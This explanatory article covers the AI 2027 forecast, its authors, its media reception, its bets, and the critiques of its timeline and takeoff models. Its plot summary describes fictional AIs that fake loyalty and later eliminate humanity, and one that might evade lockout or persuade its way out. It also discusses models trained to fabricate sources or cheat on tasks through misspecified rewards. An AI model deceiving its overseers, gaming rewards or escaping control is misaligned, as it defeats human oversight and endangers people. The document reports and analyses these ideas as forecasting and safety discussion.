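# How the AI Futures Project defended AI 2027, April to June 2025

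## What AI 2027 forecast and how it reached the public

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story about a fictional American AI company. It runs from the middle of 2025, when the company's products struggle to do simple errands on a computer, to the end of 2027, when its AIs do their own research and are better at it than any human. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and another in which a small group of people narrowly keeps control. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published the scenario online on 3 April 2025, along with several supplements on the reasoning behind its dates, and spent the next three months defending it.

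### The authors and the plot

Daniel Kokotajlo led the project. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year guess at where AI was heading. It was accurate enough to establish his reputation as a forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, went through the misses in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. Alexander thought the rest read like a slightly garbled history of the four years that followed. Kokotajlo found this too generous, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that he had got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong. He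 had also meant to carry the 2021 story all the way to superintelligence, but he felt so unsure of what would happen once AI began automating its own development that he deleted the last chapter, which AI 2027 more or less supplies.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the 2021 post. When he left in 2024, the company told him he would lose his equity, which Patel put at $2 million or more, unless he signed a promise never to criticise it. He refused. The press reported the story, OpenAI staff objected, and the company dropped the condition. Alexander gave this episode as one of his reasons for joining the project. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he means what he says about AI, though it has no bearing on whether he is right.

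His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specializes in AI hardware; and Alexander, who rewrote the team's material in a livelier style.

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its rivals trail it by three to nine months. Through 2025 and 2026 its agents (AIs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) steadily improve, and OpenBrain uses them mainly to speed up AI research. AI 2027 tracks this with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research on better algorithms moves with AI help than with human researchers alone. In the text, part of which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of work yields what would otherwise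 have taken a week and a half. By January 2027 it is 3. China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, pools its companies' research in mid-2026, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

*Our first project*, the opening post on the AI Futures Project's blog, dated the complete automation of coding to early 2027 and the intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement, to late 2027. Between those dates, the scenario splits into two endings after OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, has picked up goals nobody intended. The signs are inconclusive, because the lie detectors that go off might be giving false alarms. In the "race" ending, the company fears losing to China, so it fixes only the symptoms and carries on. Its later AIs fake loyalty until the automated economy can run without people, and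 then, around 2030, they get rid of the people. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a weaker model whose written reasoning humans can follow, rebuilds from there, and a couple of months later has AIs that obey a small committee of executives and officials. This is the good ending, but Alexander described the resulting society as "technofeudalism".

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 does nothing in the slowdown ending while humans lock it out of its shared memory, even though it would know the methods for catching it and could read the discussions about whether it had been caught. Kokotajlo, whose reply appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, called this a good objection that he had considered and decided to accept. He said that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but clumsy at office politics,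 that the committee might act out of its sight, and that an escape attempt would be very risky for it. He also granted that anyone who thinks Agent-4 could talk its way out has an argument against the slowdown ending, since that is roughly how the AI wins in the other ending. This is a significant concession, because the slowdown ending depends on the convenient assumption that Agent-4 is weak at persuasion.

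### A likeliest year that would probably be wrong

The authors did not think all this would probably happen in 2027. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the year by which he thought it as likely as not to have happened) moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept the dates because he still considered 2027 the single most likely year and, as Alexander admitted, because changing them would have been annoying. The rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland's was about 2032, and he gave AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks, only a 15–20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast outcome, meaning that things would go more slowly in four out of five futures.

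The most likely year for an event can come before the median forecast, as the team's reply to a writer called Yitzi shows. In Yitzi's alternative scenario, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and mass protest restrict the supply of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The team answered that this could well happen. If each shock has a 30% chance, none of them belongs in a story made of likely events, but at least one will probably happen.

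If the three shocks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which leaves a 66% chance of at least one. The chance of a crash alone is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%, and the same is true of a war alone or unrest alone. Each pair alone has about a 6% chance, and Yitzi's timeline, where all three happen, has under 3%. The future with no shocks is therefore more than twice as likely as any other single one, even though its chance is only about one in three. Shocks like these mostly delay AI, so they make the median later but don't change the mode.

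The result depends partly on treating the shocks as independent. A war over Taiwan, where the best chips come from, would very likely bring a market crash with it. If the two always came together, the chance of at least one shock would fall to 51%, only just enough to support the point. The team's list did end in "etc", however, and including more shocks would raise the chance again. Smaller disturbances matter much less. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that President Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data centre by 15–17%. The team accepted the figure and pointed out that the computing power used for the largest AI systems grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, 17% is roughly six weeks of growth, though the team allowed for a delay of a few months.

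Some readers must have understood at least part of this, because Alexander's launch post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But an aside in the scenario, just before January 2027, describes the coming year as "roughly our median guess", give or take a factor of five in speed. In that year AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to beating everyone at everything. The aside is about how long the intelligence explosion lasts once it starts, and it leaves the starting date open. Few people read it that carefully, and Kokotajlo added to the confusion by telling Patel that the whole thing was "trying to be sort of like our median guess". He described it better in a 2026 interview with Lawfare, a national security outlet, when he said that the team had written down its best guess at the most likely continuation at each moment. A scenario built this way can be improbable even if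 it is more probable than any other single story.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about AI catastrophe for some two decades, later wrote that he had shaken his head at the title "AI 2027" when the scenario came out. He thought the team had gained attention in 2025 by sacrificing credibility it would need in 2027, and that other people would bear the harm. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect it to help. A team member replied that it very likely would have helped, since the team had interviewed him for advice early on and nobody was strongly attached to the name. Kokotajlo had preferred "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 post, followed by "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but colleagues persuaded him to use a short title with the year in it. Others in the thread defended the title, arguing that no alternative would have drawn as many readers. Another team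 member insisted that the scenario had never been a confident prediction of AGI in 2027 and that the team had said so clearly on the website.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the team's later corrections, which suggest that readers had misunderstood the forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a full post on how its dates had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

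### The blog and the press

The blog went up alongside the scenario. These are its posts to the end of June 2025, in the order of the AI Futures Project's archive:

- Early April: *Our first project: AI 2027*, the announcement.
- 11 April: *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by Alexander, on using the length of tasks AI can complete to forecast when it will overtake programmers.
- 18 April: Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published a draft he had been sitting on for a year.
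- Late April: *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, with replies to reviewers.
- Late April: *Why America Wins*, on China.
- Between then and late June: the AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, a guess at which OpenAI models descend from which; *Make The Prompt Public*, on the hidden instructions companies give their chatbots; and *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*.
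- 28 June: *What you can do about AI 2027*, Lifland's advice to readers.

Within weeks almost a million people had visited the scenario's website. The New York Times covered it, and Kokotajlo went on the paper's technology podcast, Hard Fork. He also went on Glenn Beck's conservative talk show and, with Lifland, on Lawfare. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. On 15 May the Times columnist Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo at length in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The Times also ran the conversation under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", which left out the distinction between modal and median forecasts. Vice President J.D. Vance said he had read the report, according to *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours published when it released its own 40-minute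 video about the report.

Within a day, two large Chinese news platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, ran an article on the scenario whose timeline left out the theft of the model, the arms race and everything else involving China. Self-censorship seems a likelier cause than an official order, given that the AI 2027 website stayed open to readers in China, but outsiders can't really tell. Discussion was franker on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where one thread drew 155,480 views. Several people there objected to China's role as the villain, and others dismissed the scenario as half science fiction. Few people seem to have noticed it beyond that thread. The one full translation that researchers found had 105 views.

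Astral Codex Ten also hosted the team for an afternoon of reader questions. One reader asked why the team wasn't backing terrorism against AI researchers if it believed its own story. Several people answered that violence would do nothing for the cause and that the team was already working on the problem full time. Another reader asked what it would take for the team to call publicly for a pause, because most people the reader knew who had taken the scenario seriously had despaired. A team member replied that a "playbook" of recommendations was on its way and that, depending on what "pause" meant, they might agree. The sharpest exchange was with a reader who found the story believable up to the end of 2027 and much less so afterwards. He noted that chip production stays slow throughout the scenario while robotics, medicine and weapons take off in 2028, and asked why the obstacles to making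 chips wouldn't also slow everything else people have to build, a point Patel had pressed earlier.

### The Patel interview

Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Alexander came out on launch day and runs for just over three hours. He was sceptical at the start, and said he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing. Because he followed up on their first answers, the interview is probably the best single record of how the authors argue.

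He opened the debate by asking why something this wild shouldn't get a prior probability of 0.01%, to be raised only on extraordinary evidence. Alexander replied that there is no neutral starting point, because predicting that nothing will happen means predicting that years of steady AI progress will stop, which is also a definite claim. That answers the argument for 0.01%, but it gives much less support to the scenario's actual speed, which requires the trend to bend sharply upwards. Alexander himself put the chance of things going that fast at only about 20%.

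Patel suggested that the optimists had been wrong at every step so far, recalling friends who thought, when chatbots were new, that the rest would be easy. Alexander replied that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected date for AGI had moved from about 2050 to about 2030 in five years. Kokotajlo agreed that some people had been too bullish, "but they're not me".

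Patel then asked why models trained on so much text had never combined two facts to make a discovery, as a researcher once did by linking magnesium deficiency to migraine. Kokotajlo said that nobody had seriously trained them to. Patel thought this training sounded like a difficult engineering problem, and so a reason to expect later dates. Kokotajlo answered that in the scenario the problem is solved after coding is, with automated programmers doing the grunt work. This challenge has held up the worst of all Patel's challenges, because AI systems now make discoveries.

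Patel had heard from friends at the AI companies that a core team of 20 to 30 people makes most of the breakthroughs. He argued that if progress depended on having more researchers, Google would have moved all its cleverest staff onto the problem, and he asked why a million AI researchers would help. Kokotajlo accepted nearly all of this, and his estimates already assumed steeply diminishing returns to extra researchers. He attributed the speed-up to AIs thinking many times faster than people and getting better at choosing which experiments to run, which he called research taste. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend on research taste, and the team's figures for that were guesses.

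AI 2027 has superintelligence transforming the physical world in about a year, with a million robots a month coming off production lines about a year after the AIs set out to get them. Alexander explained that America took about three years to turn car factories into bomber factories in the Second World War, making plenty of silly mistakes, and the team assumed that a superintelligence could do it three times faster. Patel countered that inventions depend on the rest of the economy. If a million geniuses in the 1960s had needed today's computing power to cure cancer, they would first have had to work through decades of chip-making. When Kokotajlo asked him for a date by which robots could keep an economy running without people, Patel said maybe 2040. "Ten years, basically, instead of one year," said Kokotajlo, who thought they agreed on everything but the speed. He had a point, but speed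 is crucial to the plot because the AIs in the race ending can't move against humans until they no longer need them.

Patel also doubted the political forecast. A Washington journalist had just told him that no one in Congress was aware of any of this. He asked why Trump, shown an AI that could do an office job, would conclude that superintelligence was a year off rather than expect a better office worker in 2029. Kokotajlo replied that the company would set out to convince him. A president who learned of it from a whistleblower might seize the company, he said, whereas one who had seen the frightening demonstrations early might cut red tape. Patel worried that nationalisation would hand the technology to people who care more about beating China than about safety. Kokotajlo had shared that worry three years earlier, but had since lost faith in the companies, which he said lack the right incentives.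 He now leaned towards government involvement, though without much confidence in that either, because he thought the government lacks the expertise.

AI 2027 ends in disaster even though models tend to get more reliable as they get smarter. Alexander explained that some failures happen because a model is too stupid to understand what its training was for, and these do fade as models improve. Others happen because people reward the wrong thing. If raters prefer answers with sources but never check that the sources exist, they train the model to invent them, and a smarter model will invent them better. He expected more failures of this kind as companies reward agents for finishing tasks, even by cheating, and then train them on the side not to cheat. Alexander still put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the lowest estimate on the team, partly because he thought alignment might turn out all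 right by default. Kokotajlo put it at about 70%.

### Bets

The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against its forecast, and had confirmed two bets by late April. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. A superhuman coder does the coding work of AI research better and faster than the best human engineers, and runs in many copies. At even odds, the team profits on average if the chance of reaching the milestone by then is above 50%, so accepting the bet was roughly consistent with its leader's median forecast of 2028 for the whole intelligence explosion. The bet has two years left to run.

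Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like". If AI 2027 proves at least as accurate as of April 2028, he pays the team $800. Otherwise, the team pays him $100. The team breaks even if its chance of winning is one in nine, or 11%, so taking the bet committed Kokotajlo to very little. The post, which Alexander wrote or co-wrote, includes a joking protest that these odds amounted to giving Kulveit free money. Taken literally, the protest implies that AI 2027 has less than an 11% chance of matching the accuracy of "What 2026 Looks Like". The judges will come from a pool of three human forecasters and whichever three AIs are best at the time.

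Most of the other offers were essentially bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and the team didn't want to make the same bet repeatedly. It asked instead for conditional bets on what would follow if the explosion happened.

AI 2027 predicted that in 2027 only 4% of Americans would name AI when the polling company Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought this underrated how angry people would be about AIs that hack on their own. Max Harms, another reviewer, had the opposite complaint and expected the public to shrug off even very advanced models. The team kept its forecast, arguing that the most frightening abilities would stay secret and that this poll hardly moves even for things that worry a lot of people. Climate change, for example, had scored 1% the month before. The second reason is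 a good one, because Gallup (2026) asks an open-ended question, so AI has to come to mind ahead of prices, immigration and the government. In autumn 2026 Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table had no row for AI. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, stood at 1%, level with climate and the environment.

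## When AI would outperform human programmers

The intelligence explosion in AI 2027 begins when AI takes over the programming at an AI company, so the scenario's dates depend on when that could happen. Eli Lifland forecast this with Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set a demanding bar for the "superhuman coder". The company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power. The agents must also finish the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 engineers would have 15,000 agents, each doing on average as much coding in a day as its best engineer does in a month. The agents must cover every researcher's speciality, but they don't have to choose which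 experiments to run.

### Extending METR's trend

The team forecast this milestone in two ways, and the simpler one extends a trend that METR published in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that horizons on coding tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, Scott Alexander extended that trend to predict day-long tasks in 2028, year-long tasks around 2035 and tasks as long as a human life around 2040. Since the start of 2024, however, the doubling time had been closer to three and a half months. METR thought this might be because companies had started training models to work through long tasks. It leaned towards expecting the faster growth to continue, but said the companies might just have made the easiest gains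 first.

METR set its threshold at one month of work, or 167 hours, partly because a new employee takes about that long to become useful. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success. Reaching 167 hours would take a little over nine doublings, which would happen in 2030 if each doubling took seven months, or in late 2027 if each took three and a half.

Lifland and Jurkovic did the same calculation with more factors, and with ranges instead of single numbers. They put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that it lay between 2.5 and 9. Their milestone is harder than METR's, so they allowed for longer horizons. They added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they release. They also gave a 40–45% chance to superexponential growth,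 in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Alexander's argument for superexponential growth is that people use the same general skills for projects of different lengths. Someone who spends twenty years building a company takes it one stage at a time, planning and learning whatever comes next. Once an AI has those skills, longer tasks should require little new. Going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks should then be easier than going from one second to one day, although both are increases of roughly 100,000 times. This is plausible, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% over 3% or 20%.

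Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of six weeks. Lifland estimated ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought an AI that could do about six months of real work would be good enough, but he doubted that METR's tasks were a good proxy for real work. They require little background knowledge, so an AI might manage tasks much longer than six months before it could do half a year of work inside a company. METR's results for human testers also show how much its scale can differ from ordinary work. By METR's formal definition, the testers had a time horizon of only about an hour, because they tended to give up on tasks they couldn't solve.

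With all of these adjustments, both forecasters got a median of 2027.

### The sloth with an abacus

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less. The total time is D + 0.9D + 0.81D and so on, which never gets past 10D however many terms there are. If D is 4.5 months, the horizon doubles infinitely many times within 45 months, and so becomes infinite in December 2028. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum at all, and the required horizon makes surprisingly little difference. These are the dates for a start at 15 minutes in March 2025, before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research:

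| Horizon needed | Doublings | If each takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | November 2033 | August 2028 |

Peter Johnson, a reader who posted on Reddit and LessWrong, complained that this curve would produce AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". He reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, though the median slipped to 2035.

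The AI Futures Project conceded that it had built the curve quickly and crudely, and that it should have made clearer how heavily the results depended on it. But it defended the curve for the real starting point. The trend did seem to be speeding up by 2025, and the argument about general skills applies only to AIs that have begun to acquire some, which excludes the sloth. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but not the one raised by the last column of the table, where making the required task 120 times longer adds only four months. Lifland was less sure of the required horizon than of any other number, and it hardly affected the result in nearly half of the runs.

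### Adding up the gaps

The team's other defence was that it had relied more on a second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". This begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR wrote. The forecasters guess when AI will score 1.5 on it, which is roughly what the best human could manage in eight hours per task. In April 2025 the best model scored about 0.6. They then list what such an AI would still lack and guess how many months each gap would take to close at 2024's rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of guesses:

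| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Being cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
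| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation then shortens these times because AI speeds up the research along the way. In December 2025 the team disclosed a bug that had made the simulation shorten them too much. The bug could turn an intended progress multiplier of 1.87 into 3.06, and it had made the median about nine months too early.

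This method gave medians of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's final estimate was 2030 because he added some time for whatever his model had missed. FutureSearch argued in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* that an AI that writes 500-line programs in a controlled setting might still be very far from replacing engineers at a leading company.

In the third row of the table, FutureSearch's guess is six times Jurkovic's, and nobody had data that could settle the disagreement. Lifland got his own figure by multiplying several guessed ranges together, with help from OpenAI's o3-mini, and kept the answer because it seemed roughly right. This method makes forecasters think about each obstacle separately, but the result still depends on guesses.

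### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the forecast's code and published a critique almost as long as the forecast.

Titotal first disputed the reasons for the superexponential curve. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is, so it counts against the curve, and Lifland agreed to drop it. The recent speed-up could just as easily be a new steady rate or a one-off jump. The team had declined to endorse the argument that a superhuman AGI should have an infinite horizon. The remaining reason was the intuition about general skills, which titotal doubted for language models in particular, since they learn from examples and have seen far more short tasks than long ones.

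The curve also had little support from past data. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew two accelerating curves that fit them about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. Titotal then applied the team's formula for how much AI speeds up research to past years. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up work on algorithms by only 3–30%. The runs labelled "exponential" used the same formula, so they weren't exponential.

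The team had also been sharing a graph of accelerating time horizons that neither forecasting method had produced. Its caption said each doubling took 15% less time than the last, but the forecasting model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AI models, and including them would have made the fit look worse. After checking the graph against actual runs of the forecasting model, Lifland agreed that it didn't represent the model.

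Titotal thought the gaps method was in many ways the worse of the two. The write-up fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicts a score of 1.5 in 2026, but the code doesn't use that curve. It uses a range of dates that each forecaster entered. The curve also has an assumed ceiling of about 2, well above the best human's score. If the ceiling were 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. Titotal first accused the team of leaving the forecasters' dates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised.

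Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to fix most of them. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to produce a better forecast. Their reply at first said the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but Lifland later edited it to say it plausibly would. In July he moved his median for AGI to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. But the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a longer reply from December 2025, rejects most of the criticisms.

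The team had already changed some of what titotal criticized. On 8 June it had quietly posted a revised model, largely in response to Johnson. The new version treated the 10% as uncertain, let superexponential growth start later in a run, and took better account of diminishing returns to research. The last change delayed the dates the most. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 on the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the gaps method. Titotal considered the new version an improvement in some ways but saw no better justification for the superexponential curve, which growth now eventually followed in about 90% of runs.

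The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, called titotal's work high quality and praised titotal for sharing the code and letting the AI 2027 authors check a draft. Mowshowitz objected mainly to the word "bad" in titotal's title, since readers could have seen how strongly titotal disagreed without it.

Titotal was mostly right about the modelling. The simulations added little to the forecasters' own judgement and made it look more rigorous than it was. But that doesn't make 2027 implausible. Titotal ended with six curves that each arguably fit the data, without endorsing any of them, and three reach Jurkovic's six-week threshold by the middle of 2027.

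### Private data, reliability and tariffs

The host of AI Explained thought AI would get top scores on programming benchmarks before it became a good programmer. Lifland commented that the gaps method was meant to account for the difference between benchmarks and real work, and that it was reasonable to think the difference was larger. The host replied that the forecast had ignored two of his four main concerns. He expected AI to beat people on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but he doubted that this would carry over to specialist work. He argued that some of the necessary data belongs to companies that know its value and will ration it, so even brilliant models will have odd weaknesses. He also thought 80% was a shockingly low success rate to require of a fully autonomous system, since some uses, such as cyberwarfare, need 99% or better.

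The point about data seems weak for this milestone, because an AI company already owns the code its AI programmers would work on. The point about reliability is stronger. Lifland and Jurkovic called their 80% threshold highly uncertain, and METR had found that going from 50% to 80% success cuts a model's time horizon about fivefold. If a stricter standard cut it fivefold again, the delay would be about ten months, assuming horizons double every 4.5 months. Programmers can also test code before anyone relies on it, which is not possible with a first strike.

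The team used the same kind of arithmetic when it replied to Azhar that AI systems grow too fast for the extra cost of tariffs to matter much. It admitted that a full recession might matter more, but expected even that to take only a fixed percentage off an exponential trend. This reasoning holds only while the exponential growth continues. Lifland and Jurkovic's own simulation halves the growth of computing power from 2029, because investment can't keep rising so fast, so a setback that pushed the milestone past 2029 would delay it more than the same setback would in 2026.

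### What happened to the dates

On METR's measure, the first year went roughly as the team had guessed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. The 2025 figure almost exactly matches the 4.5 months Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen. In March 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Weeks earlier she had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but after the new result that prediction seemed too conservative to her.

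None of this shows whether growth is superexponential. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models, and that the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from about an hour in early 2025, a year of steady 4.5-month doublings gives a horizon of a little over six hours. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the last, the horizon is just under eight hours. Both figures fall within the interval.

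The team's forecasts first moved later. By November 2025, Lifland's median for AGI had reached 2035. At the end of December, the team released a new model that replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. After news articles reported the new dates, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) traced the gradual shifts in the team's forecasts since the scenario came out.

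In February 2026, the team's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the team later raised to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. The time horizons METR measured were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical April 2025 model run that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that titotal had complained about.

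The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the team had predicted. This was a serious problem for the grade, because that boost drives the scenario. A reply pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figures, which is at least evidence that customers found the models useful.

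In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again, putting Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, to 4 and 4.5 months. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. That figure, which had caused so much trouble in 2025, was still a guess.

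By August the team had largely given up on that quantity. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a forecasting method, because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite one did. They gave more weight to coding uplift, or how much faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo put the milestone at an uplift of 20. He estimated that uplift was then 2 and that the part above 1 doubled every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date around May 2028. He was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave about the same answer, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also warned that the authors might have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that fit what they already believed.

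Lifland said in the same post that his 2030 forecast for the superhuman coder now looked better than his old model's forecast of December 2028. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, to arrive in 2027. That milestone arrives when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

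The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The team inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the low end, AI would be speeding up research by only about a quarter, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

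## How fast progress would become once AI did the research

A superhuman coder can write and run any experiment, but people still decide which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. They assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and that training runs get no bigger afterwards, so all further progress comes from better software. Their median estimate was about a year.

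### A century of research in a year

The argument has four premises:

1. Three more milestones follow the superhuman coder. Human researchers without AI, working on a fixed stock of chips, would need more than a century to reach them all.
2. AI speeds up this research, and it does so more at each milestone than at the one before.
3. The shortage of chips limits the speed-up, but still leaves it very large.
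4. No other part of the work holds back the rest.

| Milestone | What it can do | Progress multiplier | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Months with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding | 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job | 25 | 19 | 4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beats the best researcher by twice as much as the best beats the median | 250 | 95 | 2 |
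| Superintelligence | Has that kind of lead in every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | – |

The last column follows from the two before it. For example, between the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent one, the multiplier climbs from 25 to 250 and averages about 64, so 19 years of work takes under four months. The three gaps add up to about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave a median of thirteen months, because some steps could take far longer than expected. Its 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

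The human-only times are guesses about diminishing returns. To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that building an AI as good as a company's median researcher takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that matching the best researcher takes another 5, which raises the total by half. The next gap is twice as large, so they raised the total by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. If they had supposed that matching the best researcher takes another 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would have given 60 years instead of 19. Their 80% range for the 19-year gap was 2.3 to 380 years, and for the last gap it was 2.4 to a million years.

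These numbers also imply a very strong feedback loop. In the forecast, each doubling of the total research done gives about four doublings of research speed. Progress can keep accelerating on its own only if that figure is above one; otherwise it slows down. Tom Davidson, who published an influential model of takeoff in 2023, had put the figure at 2 and later lowered it to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI thought it was probably near or below one. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that Davidson mostly measures how little computing power new methods need to match old AIs, which misses abilities that old methods would never have reached. They said Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best computer. This is a reasonable point, but they admitted that such gains are harder to measure, so the highest of the three estimates has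 the least data behind it.

### Why 900 times the labour gives 25 times the speed

Like superhuman coders, superhuman AI researchers are by definition 30 times as fast as the best human and 30 times as numerous as the company's own staff. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in labour, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it would speed up progress by a factor of only 25, mainly because the researchers would be short of chips.

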